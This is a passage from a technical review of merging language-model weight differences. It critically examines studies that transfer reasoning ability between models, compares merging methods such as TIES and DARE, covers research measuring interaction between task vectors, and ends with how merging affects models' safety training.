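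Lasbordes and colleagues also separated reading from reasoning by giving each model the same tests in English and in its own training language, while it continued to reason in its training language. The Swahili model scored 67.0 on the Swahili questions and 72.4 on the English ones, even though its fine-tuning had contained no English. The Chinese model scored 3.7 points higher on the English questions, and the French, German and Spanish models scored 1.3 to 1.4 points higher. Much of what the Swahili model learned about reasoning therefore worked on English questions too. But it still understood English questions better than Swahili ones after training on 10 billion tokens of Swahili, and better reasoning layers can't correct errors that come from misreading the question.

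## Moving reasoning ability

The models in the six-language experiment learned to reason by imitating worked solutions. Many reasoning models also go through expensive reinforcement learning, and adding the resulting weight difference to other models might transfer what was learned.

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tested the transfer of reasoning ability on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. For each size, they found two public models fine-tuned on GSM8K, one with supervised learning and the other with GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a problem and favours those that score above the group's average. They subtracted the supervised model's parameters from the GRPO model's, hoping to cancel what both had learned about the dataset and keep the effect of reinforcement learning.

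### What the subtraction leaves

Suppose both donors started from θ₀, GRPO changed the parameters by g, and supervised fine-tuning changed them by s. The difference is g − s. Adding it to the supervised donor gives

(θ₀ + s) + (g − s) = θ₀ + g

which is the GRPO donor again, so this would not test transfer at all. With a different recipient, θ₀ + r, the sum is

θ₀ + r + g − s

This is a new model, but subtracting s makes any gain harder to attribute to g. If training on GSM8K's short solutions made the supervised donor's answers too brief, subtracting s could improve the recipient even if g contributed nothing. This problem doesn't arise if reinforcement learning starts from the supervised model, because then g = s + ρ, where ρ is the change from reinforcement learning, and g − s = ρ. Zbeeb and colleagues' description fits both cases, since they present the donors as parallel branches but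 also call the GRPO model "further trained".

Zbeeb and colleagues name the recipient as Alibaba's official Qwen2.5-Instruct, but one table labels its score "SFT Baseline", which suggests the supervised donor. The other scores mostly settle which it was. If the recipient had been the supervised donor, the sum would have been identical to the GRPO donor and scored the same with the same prompt. But with the prompt "Think step by step", the 1.5B GRPO donor scored 46.8% on GSM8K and the sum scored 50.0%. The 7B scores were 57.3% and 60.3%. The recipient was therefore a different model, and the experiment does test transfer. It may be an easy test, though. The paper doesn't say which checkpoint the donors started from, and if it was Qwen2.5-Instruct, then r = 0 and the recipient was the donors' own base.

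### Gains from the difference and from the prompt

BigBenchHard, in the table below, is a collection of difficult puzzles, of which Zbeeb and colleagues used five kinds.

| Accuracy (%) | Recipient | GRPO donor, with prompt | Recipient + difference | Recipient + difference, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 45.1 | 46.8 | 47.7 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval, 1.5B | 54.9 | 51.8 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
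| BigBenchHard, 1.5B | 6.7 | 16.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 |
| GSM8K, 7B | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval, 7B | 76.8 | 76.2 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| BigBenchHard, 7B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

For the 1.5B model, Zbeeb and colleagues report that adding the difference and using the prompt together gained 4.9 points on GSM8K, 4.3 on HumanEval and 12.3 on BigBenchHard. Without the prompt, adding the difference gained 2.6, 2.2 and 10.2 points. They didn't test the unchanged recipient with the prompt, which might have raised its scores too. Each score comes from a single run, and the unchanged model scored 45.1% on GSM8K in one table and 45.7% in another.

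Subtracting the difference from the 1.5B recipient lowered its GSM8K score to 33.4%, a reported loss of 11.8 points. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the difference contains reasoning ability. But many changes of that size might damage a model, and the paper didn't test a random change for comparison.

The recipients' low starting scores suggest that the tests missed much of what they could do. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives GSM8K scores of 64.1% (1.5B) and 85.7% (7B) for the older Qwen2 instruct models. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) shows that the newer 7B model is much better at mathematics, scoring 75.5% on MATH compared with 52.9% for its predecessor. Yet Zbeeb and colleagues measured only 55.3% for the newer model on GSM8K. Even after they added both the parameter difference and the prompt, it remained 25 points below the older model's published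 score.

The largest gain, on BigBenchHard, is especially doubtful. Two of the five kinds of puzzle offer seven options and another offers four, so a model that guessed on those three and got the other two entirely wrong would average about 11%. The 1.5B recipient scored lower, at 6.7%, probably because many of its answers were not in the expected form. Zbeeb and colleagues also noticed that adding the difference made answers more consistently formatted.

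The gains persisted when they added irrelevant numbers to the problems or shuffled the sentences, but better formatting would help there too.

### Recipients with training of their own

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Knowledge is Not Enough*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a set of documents, then used reinforcement learning to make it better at answering questions about them from memory. Because reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, the difference in parameters before and after it is just ρ. They added ρ in full to copies of Qwen2.5-7B they had fine-tuned on other documents.

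Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 56.9% on questions about single encyclopaedia passages, and from 30.1% to 38.1% with documents averaging over 21,000 tokens. In another experiment, the donor was trained to use online tools related to films, and the recipient was tested on tools in 20 other categories. The recipient's average success rate rose from 21.9% to 32.2%, with a gain in every category.

They also compared the transfer with reinforcement learning on the target documents. On ten long documents, the fine-tuned recipient scored 32.9%, and adding the difference raised this to 44.6%. Direct reinforcement learning reached 44.0% after 75 steps and 46.2% after 100, which took 91 minutes per document on eight A100 processors. Adding the difference before fine-tuning on the target documents, rather than after, gave only 36.5%. The order had also mattered for chat ability in Chinese.

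Tang and colleagues attribute the transfer's success to the near-zero cosine similarity, about −0.002, between the parameter changes from supervised fine-tuning and those from reinforcement learning. This is a weak explanation, because orthogonal changes can still interfere. They also found a similarity of only 0.026 between the changes from reinforcement learning on two sets of documents. The skill transferred even though learning it twice changed the parameters in almost unrelated directions, so many different changes may produce it.

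These tasks mostly required recalling facts and recovering from tool errors, which is quite different from solving a long mathematics problem. The tool training also rewarded correct formatting, which may explain part of that gain.

In *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025) transferred the ability to reason at greater length. Their donor was Nemotron-Nano, a reasoning model that Nvidia built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They subtracted the Instruct model's parameters from Nemotron-Nano's and added the difference to Tülu 3 8B, which was fine-tuned separately from the same base model. The table includes results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult problems from a US competition for high-school students.

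| Accuracy (%) | Tülu 3 | Tülu 3 + difference | Nemotron-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 39.6 | 83.4 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 4.6 | 55.9 | 58.4 |
| Average of six reasoning tests | 29.3 | 63.3 | 69.7 |
| IFEval | 83.5 | 59.7 | 79.0 |
| Average of five other tests | 46.4 | 39.0 | 44.4 |

The transfer closed 84% of the gap on the reasoning tests, with scores averaged over eight runs. Better formatting is very unlikely to explain the AIME gain, because Tülu 3 would already have had to solve about half the problems and write nearly all its correct answers in a form the grader couldn't read. But the instruction-following score fell by 24 points, to well below those of both parent models.

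Horoi and colleagues also tried aligning Tülu 3's internal axes with those of Llama 3.1 Instruct before adding the parameter differences. This raised the reasoning average only to 63.8% or 64.4%, depending on the method, which suggests that the two models' parameters already corresponded well. One version of the alignment kept the IFEval score at 80.1% but lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder general-knowledge test, from 28.3% to 12.5%.

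This result is the strongest evidence that plain addition can transfer extended reasoning between separately fine-tuned models. The parameter difference reflects everything Nvidia did to turn the Instruct model into Nemotron-Nano, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Japanese models

In *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used s1-32B as the donor, a model that had learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They subtracted Qwen-32B's parameters from those of s1-32B and added the difference to EZO, a Japanese model also derived from Qwen. They tested the resulting model on AIME 2024 in English and in a corrected machine translation into Japanese.

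| Correct answers out of 30 | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 4 | 7 |
| s1-32B (donor) | 9 | 14 |
| EZO (recipient) | 4 | 7 |
| EZO, λ = 0.25 | 6 | 8 |
| EZO, λ = 0.5 | 7 | 13 |
| EZO, λ = 0.75 | 10 | 15 |
| EZO, λ = 1 | 10 | 16 |

The combined model got slightly more answers right than the donor, but with 30 problems and one run, a lead of one or two could be chance. The grading is a bigger weakness, because Oguchi and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a long calculation has many chances to include the right one by accident.

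EZO also scored the same as Qwen-32B in both languages, so its Japanese training made no visible difference on this test. Oguchi and colleagues don't report which language the combined model reasoned in, or whether it lost any Japanese ability. The experiment therefore can't show that the model combined s1's reasoning with EZO's Japanese.

The Japanese company rinna had already released a related model in March 2025. It took a Qwen2.5 model with continued pretraining in Japanese and added 0.8 times the difference between QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model, and the Qwen2.5 base, leaving out the embeddings (*QwQ Bakeneko 32B*, 2025). It then trained the combined model on 1,300 samples generated by DeepSeek-R1. On a general set of Japanese tests, the final model scored 78.31, compared with 76.12 for QwQ-32B and 79.18 for the Japanese model before the addition. In Japanese conversation, it scored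 8.81 out of 10 on first replies, compared with 8.58 for QwQ-32B. rinna gives no scores from before the final training, so it is unknown how much the addition contributed.

### A merge that reasoned better in English than in Thai

*Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai et al., 2025) combines Typhoon2 70B, a Thai chat model, with DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B, a reasoning model. Both come from the Llama 3 family. The reasoning model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The merging method, DARE, randomly drops some of the weight differences and enlarges the rest. The merge gives the reasoning model a 75% share in most layers, falling to 12.5% in the last, to protect Thai output.

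They tried merging the original models directly, and also fine-tuning the Thai model first on about 24,000 reasoning examples.

| Score (%) | AIME, English | AIME, Thai | MATH-500, English | MATH-500, Thai | IFEval, Thai | Acceptable Thai replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoon2 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 66.2 | 60.9 | 81.4 | 98.8 |
| R1 Distill | 63.3 | 40.0 | 88.4 | 78.7 | 74.3 | 19.0 |
| Direct merge | 46.6 | 20.0 | 88.2 | 67.9 | 58.6 | 90.8 |
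| Fine-tuning only | 10.0 | 16.6 | 72.8 | 67.9 | 60.9 | 98.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then merge | 63.3 | 46.6 | 90.4 | 83.5 | 75.9 | 96.0 |

The direct merge kept the reasoning model's MATH-500 score in English but lost 11 points in Thai, probably because Thai questions often failed to trigger reasoning. Only 65.0% of the direct merge's responses included a separate reasoning section, compared with 99.9% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning and merging together matched the reasoning model in English and beat it in Thai, though neither was enough alone. Pipatanakul and colleagues estimate the computing cost at $120. The same procedure also worked on SEA-LION, another Southeast Asian model.

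Most of the fine-tuning examples with Thai questions and solutions kept R1's reasoning in English, so the procedure mainly teaches a model to reason in English and answer in Thai. Making a model reason in the user's language tends to lower its accuracy, as *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) and the six-language experiment found. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), further training made an 8B model reason entirely in Japanese. It stayed competitive with English reasoning on most English tests but did worse on Japanese ones, perhaps because most of the reasoning tasks it trained on were in English.

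### When addition destroys reasoning

In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned for safety. The reasoning model scored 87.2% on GSM8K and 60.0% on AIME, and the safety model scored 69.4% and 13.3%. Plain addition produced a model that did worse than both, with 62.2% and 6.7%. DARE and TIES did far worse, with GSM8K scores below 1%.

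The distance between the subtracted models may explain much of this. DeepSeek made its 7B model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already had extensive further pretraining in mathematics. Subtracting the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B therefore leaves a difference that includes the effects of that pretraining as well as those of the reasoning examples. In the successful transfer to Tülu 3, Horoi and colleagues subtracted the model Nvidia had started from.

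Yang and colleagues instead blame the choice of parameters. They found that adding only the 10% of the reasoning changes with the smallest gradients gave Qwen2.5-7B a GSM8K score of 83.2%, while adding those with the largest gradients made it collapse. Their method keeps the low-gradient reasoning changes and the high-gradient safety changes, and drops any parameter that both selections include. The resulting model scored 86.3% on GSM8K but only 33.3% on AIME, so it still lacked much of the ability to solve harder problems.

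### Controls for format, length and existing ability

A higher score after adding a reasoning difference could mean that the recipient formats its answers better, writes longer ones, or more reliably uses an ability it already had. To test whether formatting explains the gain, researchers could show the unchanged recipient examples of the expected format, give every model the same prompt, and use a grader that recognises a correct final answer in any form. For *Reasoning Vectors*, the simplest check is to give the unchanged recipient the "Think step by step" prompt.

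Response length is harder to separate from reasoning, because writing out more steps is part of how these models solve problems. One test would be to have the unchanged recipient keep generating text until its response is as long as the combined model's. Another would be to add a difference from a donor trained on equally long answers with faulty reasoning. Oguchi and colleagues could also measure accidental matches by grading each response against the answer to a different problem.

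Researchers could check whether the recipient already had the ability by sampling the unchanged model many times on each problem. If it sometimes solves the same problems as the combined model, the parameter difference may only have made those successes more frequent. This would still be useful, but it would not show that the difference added a new ability.

Finally, researchers could add a random difference, as in the THESEUS experiment. With parallel donors like those in the algebra above, they could also add g alone and subtract s alone to see whether the gain comes from reinforcement learning or from undoing the supervised fine-tuning.

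## Interference between weight differences

TIES and DARE are both meant to reduce interference, but they failed badly when Yang and colleagues merged a reasoning model with a safety model. Papers on merging often use "interference" more broadly than the earlier definition, for anything that makes a combination worse than its parts. This broader sense covers several different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

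### Conflict, size and interaction

Two weight differences conflict when they change the same parameter in opposite directions. If one raises it by 0.6 and the other lowers it by 0.4, their sum raises it by only 0.2. Each change partly undoes the other, even if their effects add up exactly.

Adding many differences can move a model too far from its base even if the differences don't conflict. If n differences are orthogonal and equally long, their sum is √n times as long as each one, and their average is 1/√n times as long. With twelve differences, the sum is about 3.5 times as long as each one, and the average is about 0.29 times as long.

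Two weight differences can also interact when they change no parameters in common, as in the earlier w₁·w₂ example. One has to run the combined model to detect this, since it can't be seen by comparing the values of the two differences.

A merged model that performs poorly may still contain what the original fine-tuned models learned. *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (2024) found that different tasks mostly use different weights. Applying a separate mask for each task to the combined difference recovered over 99% of single-task accuracy. The paper also found weights that matter to only one task and harm the merged model. Much of the accuracy lost in merging therefore comes from the other tasks' changes, though using a different mask for each task gives up the convenience of a single model.

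### TIES, DARE and Breadcrumbs

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed their method to deal with conflicts and with small, unimportant changes that dilute important ones when models are averaged. It has three steps:

1. In each difference, keep a fixed percentage of the entries, those with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each parameter, add the remaining entries and note the sign of the total.
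3. Average the nonzero entries that have this sign and ignore the others.

TIES multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base model. The table shows TIES applied to two small differences, A and B, with only the two largest entries of each kept. The last two rows use the other methods described below.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference A | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
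| Difference B | −0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Plain sum | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A after trimming | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B after trimming | −0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| DARE, one possible draw (half dropped) | 1.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Breadcrumbs | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

For parameter 1, the trimmed entries add up to a positive 0.2, so TIES keeps A's 0.6 in full and discards B's −0.4. For parameter 3, both entries are positive and TIES averages them to 0.4, half the plain sum. So TIES keeps the larger change when the signs conflict, even though it isn't necessarily the more useful one, and adds less than plain addition where the differences agree. If A were a chat difference and B the recipient's language training, TIES would remove part of the language training.

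The method assumes that small weight changes hardly matter. In models fine-tuned on eleven tasks, Yadav and colleagues found that keeping the largest 20% of the changes worked about as well as keeping them all. The assumption failed for Bandarkar and colleagues' models fine-tuned for mathematics, which needed most of their changes.

TIES also treats the sign with the larger total as correct. To test how much the signs matter, Yadav and colleagues used the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks together. This raised the merged model's average from 66.4% to 72.0%, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1%. Correct signs evidently help a lot, but the voting rule often picks the wrong ones.

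In merges of seven tasks, TIES beat plain addition by 0.7 points on T5-Base and 3.6 on T5-Large when λ was chosen on held-out data. With fixed settings, it scored 3.5 points lower than plain addition on T5-Base. When Yadav and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, fixing λ at 1 lowered the T5-Base score by 2.5 points, while omitting the trimming or the sign vote lowered it by about 1.5 each. When they merged only two tasks, both TIES and plain addition kept nearly all the donors' accuracy, and the advantage of TIES appeared as they merged more tasks. An ordinary transfer combines just two differences, the recipient's and the donor's, so it may gain little from TIES.

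DARE, short for "drop and rescale", doesn't look at signs or sizes. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each entry δ to zero with probability p and otherwise replace it with δ/(1 − p). Its expected value is then

p·0 + (1 − p)·δ/(1 − p) = δ

If some of the weight changes from fine-tuning are dropped at random and the rest are scaled up to compensate, the expected change to each weight stays the same. A matrix multiplication adds up inputs multiplied by weights, so the layer's expected output stays the same too. In experiments, 90% of the changes in fine-tuned models could be dropped this way with little loss, and up to 99% in models with 70 billion parameters. Dropping 30% or 40% without rescaling made results noticeably worse.

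But each entry becomes much noisier. Its variance is δ²p/(1 − p), so at p = 0.9 the standard deviation is three times the entry's size. Much of this noise cancels when a layer adds up thousands of products, but the rest is proportional to the size of the changes. Yu and colleagues found that DARE worked well after supervised fine-tuning, which usually changed parameters by less than 0.002, but failed when continued pretraining produced changes of around 0.03. A developer who adds chat ability to a language-adapted model could therefore use DARE on the chat difference, but probably not on the language difference.

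When DARE drops 90% of the entries in each of two differences, the remaining entries overlap in only about 1% of parameters. But it also makes the remaining entries ten times as large, so conflicts are rarer but more severe. The expected value of the merged parameter is still the plain sum, which is 0.2 for parameter 1 in the table. There is little reason to expect DARE alone to beat plain addition where the first-order argument for adding effects holds.

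According to Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Breadcrumbs discards both the largest and the smallest changes in each layer. Removing the largest and smallest entry of each difference in the table leaves parameter 1 with B's −0.4, whereas TIES kept A's 0.6. Breadcrumbs is based on the assumption that some of the largest changes do more harm than good, whereas TIES relies on them to carry the ability. The example exaggerates the contrast because it removes a quarter of the entries at each end.

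### Whether these methods beat plain addition

In the comparison on Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish, no method was best everywhere. Hitit and colleagues ran a much larger test with four instruction-following models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. For each model, they downloaded twelve public fine-tuned versions for uses such as medicine, finance and Italian. They merged random sets of two to twelve versions and tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the starting model, in percentage points.

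| | 2 models merged | 6 models merged | 12 models merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Model Stock averages the models and moves the result back toward the starting model, especially when the differences point in different directions. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest directions of each difference and makes them orthogonal to one another. Iso-C gives every direction of the combined difference the same strength. Hitit and colleagues conclude that only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably improved results. With twelve models merged, it also beat the best single fine-tuned version for three of the four starting models. This is a respectable result, since only a quarter of the individual versions beat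 their starting model.

But the "task arithmetic" that Hitit and colleagues tested was an average, because the merging software divided the sum by the number of models. They set λ to 1 for this average. For TIES they used 0.1, the best value they found, which kept the TIES models' weights very close to the starting point. The experiment therefore can't show whether TIES would beat a full sum, and it didn't include DARE or Breadcrumbs.

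The tests of λ are more informative about excessive size. With averaging, accuracy barely changed for λ between 0.1 and 1.9 but fell sharply at λ = 10, which for twelve differences is equivalent to adding five-sixths of their full sum. When Hitit and colleagues turned averaging off, accuracy also fell quickly as λ rose. The differences were nearly orthogonal, so this is further evidence that orthogonality doesn't prevent a sum from reducing accuracy. TSV-Merge and Iso-C did the most damage, and they also moved the models much farther than the other methods, often by more than 100 units of Euclidean distance compared with less than 50. But they changed the direction as well as the size, so the distance may not be the only cause.

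TIES became less accurate as λ rose, even though it also takes an average. Hitit and colleagues suggest that unrelated changes normally cancel when averaged, which keeps the model close to its starting weights, and that TIES prevents this by removing the entries that disagree. If so, some of the cancellation that TIES treats as interference is useful. When they merged three mathematics models with three medical ones, the combined models did about as well in each field as merges of models from that field alone. The problems in the main experiment may therefore come from mixing models without clear roles.

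Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a smaller comparison involving DARE and Breadcrumbs in *Training-free LLM Merging for Multi-task Learning*. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct on English medical exam questions and another on Chinese ones, then merged the two.

| | English exam | Chinese exam |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.4% | 74.6% |
| English specialist | 59.1% | 83.8% |
| Chinese specialist | 54.5% | 88.6% |
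| Task arithmetic | 59.5% | 88.8% |
| TIES | 59.1% | 88.8% |
| DARE | 58.7% | 88.7% |
| Breadcrumbs | 58.8% | 88.6% |

The methods differ by less than a point on the English exam, which has only 400 test questions. Every merged model roughly matched the better specialist in each language, so there was little interference for the more elaborate methods to remove. When Fu and colleagues merged exam models with models trained to write free-form medical answers, the methods ranked differently on different measures. Their own method, which removes or shrinks changes in the layers that conflict most, had the largest average improvement, but it requires testing the effect of individual layers on each task.

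### Measuring interaction

Benchmark scores mix conflict, size and interaction together. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, isolated the interaction by comparing the combined model with a prediction made from each difference alone. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on mathematics, code, general instructions and safe responses, using LoRA adapters and three random seeds per task. For each pair of differences, they made the models

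θ(α, β) = θ_base + ατ_a + βτ_b

with α and β each taking the values 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.2. This gives a grid of 49 models. Those along the edges contain at most one difference, and the 36 inside contain both. They also rescaled all the differences to the same length, so that a pair couldn't appear to interact more just because its differences were longer.

Let ℓ(α, β) be the scores that a model gives to each possible next token after a prompt. If the two differences don't interact, the scores should be

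ℓ_add = ℓ(α, 0) + ℓ(0, β) − ℓ(0, 0)

Suppose the base model gives a token a score of 1.0, the code difference alone raises it to 1.8, and the safety difference alone raises it to 1.3. Adding both increases to the base score predicts 2.1 for the combined model. If the combined model gives 2.6, the extra 0.5 comes from interaction. Unlike the first-order formula, this prediction allows each difference to have a nonlinear effect on its own, because it uses scores from models that contain that difference at the same strength.

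They converted the predicted and actual scores into probabilities and measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The interaction ratio is

R = average JSD(combined model, additive prediction) / average JSD(combined model, base model)

Both averages cover the 36 inner models and 60 prompts. An R of 5% means that the combined model is a twentieth as far from the prediction as it is from the base model.

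The main test compared code plus safety with code plus mathematics. Both pairs used the same code difference.

| Prompts | R, code + mathematics | R, code + safety | Contrast (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | 6.0 | 4.14 to 7.93 |
| Instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | 7.6 | 5.59 to 9.69 |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | 2.0 | −0.03 to 4.14 |
| Mathematics | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 | −0.83 to 0.91 |

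The interaction within the same combined models therefore varies greatly with the prompt. The contrast on code prompts also appeared in Qwen2.5 at 0.5B (6.2 points) and 7B (9.5), in Llama 3.1 8B (4.9), and after full fine-tuning of the 0.5B model (4.4), so it isn't specific to LoRA or one model family. Qwen2.5 7B also showed a contrast of 2.0 points on mathematics prompts.

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that two tasks conflict. Two code differences from separate training runs had an R of 9.3% on code prompts, higher than code plus safety, though Zhu and colleagues had expected the opposite. They point out that combining two versions of the same training roughly doubles the movement in one direction, so curvature in that direction may account for some of the ratio. A random difference of the same length as the code difference hardly interacted with it, with R between 0.1% and 0.5%.

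### Predicting the order for new pairs

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the pattern extended to new tasks. Before training models on summarisation and English-to-French translation, they predicted that both tasks would interact strongly with instructions and safety, moderately with code and weakly with mathematics. They therefore expected each of the four strongly interacting pairs to have a higher ratio than each of the two weakly interacting ones. All eight comparisons went the predicted way when averaged over six kinds of prompt. The ratios ranged from 9.4% to 16.6% for the four pairs predicted to be high, and were 6.1% and 8.5% for the two predicted to be low.

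The eight correct predictions out of eight are weaker evidence than they seem, because the pairs share the same few fine-tuned models. Zhu and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.083, the lowest their design allowed. The high pairs also beat the moderate ones in only five of eight comparisons. The predictions were always right on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, but only half the time on code prompts and three times in eight on mathematics prompts.

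Simple summaries of the weights did not predict the order for the new pairs. This counts against the idea behind TIES that the signs of the changes show where two differences will interfere.

### How the prompt format changes the result

People usually test fine-tuned models with prompts in a fixed template, which adds wording around the user's request. Zhu and colleagues trained all their models with the Alpaca template, which introduces the request as an instruction and marks where the response begins. They measured the contrast between code plus safety and code plus mathematics on 60 public code prompts in three formats.

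| Format of the same 60 prompts | Contrast (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 6.9 | 3.7 to 10.9 |
| Alpaca, used in training | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| ChatML, not used in training | 12.5 | 7.7 to 20.9 |

ChatML, Qwen's own chat template, was predicted to reduce the contrast too, but the contrast nearly doubled. The effect seems to depend on whether fine-tuning used the template.

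R is a fraction, so it could have shrunk because its denominator grew, without any decrease in the interaction. A companion study, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), found that this is what happened. The Alpaca template raised the average divergence between the fine-tuned models' outputs and the base model's about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32. The interaction didn't shrink, and in some cases it was more than twice as large as without the template. Two other instruction templates also increased the denominator, by 11 to 35 times, while a piece of ordinary text of the same length did not reduce R.

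However, the objection doesn't explain the original contrast on code prompts. On those prompts, the numerator of R was 4.7 times as large for code plus safety as for code plus mathematics, while the denominator was only 1.4 times as large. On mathematics prompts, the numerator and denominator both rose by a factor of about 2.4. The contrast of 0.1 there means that interaction grew in proportion to the total change, so it doesn't show that the safety difference caused no extra interaction.

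The template's effect also depends on how many differences are combined. In the Alpaca template, the ratio rose from 0.003 with two differences to 0.82 with six, because the interaction grew while the denominator stayed almost the same. Merging can therefore look nearly additive with two models but far from additive with six, even in the same template.

### Interaction and collapse

Zhu also tested whether interaction is what makes merged models fail. Take the activations entering a layer in four models: the base (h₀), the base plus each difference (h_A and h_B), and the base plus both (h_AB). The interaction in that layer is

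I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h₀

which is zero if the effects add exactly. Zhu subtracted I from the combined model's activations while it processed a prompt. In early layers this achieved little, because later layers rebuilt about 99% of the interaction. Near the output, it did reduce the interaction measured in the token probabilities.

In merged models whose performance had collapsed, though, removing the interaction between the weight differences repaired almost nothing. The code score didn't change in one set of collapsed models, and at most 4% of the lost performance returned in another set, at 7B. Removing the interaction continuously while the model wrote its answers didn't help either. The separate effects of the differences, added together without any interaction, were enough to make the model fail, which isn't interference by the strict definition. Zhu found that the damage depended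 on how far the differences moved the model, so reducing λ, which scales the differences, is a more promising remedy than removing the interaction.

The interaction ratio is also a poor guide to choosing a merging method. Zhu compared plain addition with trimming alone, TIES and DARE, and none of the three lowered the ratio. TIES roughly doubled it, even though it preserved performance best in the smaller collapsed models. This is probably because, as Zhu and colleagues had found, TIES shrank the combined change to between 40% and 70% of the plain sum. A prediction based on adding the full effects is therefore too high, and the shortfall is counted as interaction. When Zhu used the same reference for all four methods, their ratios were almost identical, although their performance differed greatly. The distance between the merged model's late activations and those of the individual fine-tuned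 models did rank the methods correctly.

### What ordinary benchmarks can detect

Zhu and colleagues also ran the combined models on 164 problems from HumanEval+ and 378 from MBPP+, two benchmarks that execute the programs a model writes. The score, pass@1, is the share of problems solved on the first attempt. For each pair they calculated the interaction in these scores,

S_AB − S_A − S_B + S₀

and compared its absolute size for code plus safety and code plus mathematics. On HumanEval+, the contrast was 4.1 points with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 12.6. On MBPP+, it was −0.1 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 2.4. Both intervals include zero.

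Zhu and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks miss interaction that their own measurement detects. But the interaction may have had little effect on whether the programs worked. Their ratio covers only the first token after the prompt, and a shift in its probabilities needn't change the program that follows. When they extended the measurement to whole reference answers, the contrast fell to 3.7 points on code and rose to 1.9 on mathematics. They tried four times to link the interaction to the merged models' behaviour and failed each time.

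The HumanEval+ interval is too wide to decide between these explanations, since it includes both no difference and a difference of 12 points. A benchmark can show whether a merged model still solves the problems its users care about, and would easily have identified the collapsed models, but it can't show that two weight differences have combined without interacting, especially if every prompt uses the training template. Zhu and colleagues recommend also testing on prompts without the template. This matters most when people will use the merged model in a format that wasn't in its donor's training data.

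## What happens to safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and avoid toxic replies. This safety training changes the same parameters as the rest of chat training, so adding or subtracting parameter differences can change its effects. Adding the difference produced by chat training may transfer refusals to the new model along with the ability to chat. Adding a difference for some other ability may weaken refusals the recipient already had. Developers can also try to reduce an unwanted trait, such as toxicity, by fine-tuning a model to show it and then subtracting the resulting difference. Researchers usually measure safety by the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe reply, as judged by another language model.

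### Refusal inside a chat difference

Adding the Llama 2 chat difference made Huang and colleagues' Chinese models refuse many more harmful requests. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) found the same for specialist models in English. Its method, MergeAlign, adds the full chat difference to a version of Llama 3 8B further trained on medicine or finance. On two collections of harmful prompts, with 3,021 and 659 examples, the combined models were about as safe as Meta's own chat model, and they kept nearly all of the specialists' skill in medicine or finance. The usual alternative is to train the specialist on pairs of better and worse answers. With a LoRA adapter, this training made the medical model about 15% safer, did little for the finance model, and reduced the specialist skill of both. Training all the parameters might have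 worked better, but it takes far more computation than addition.

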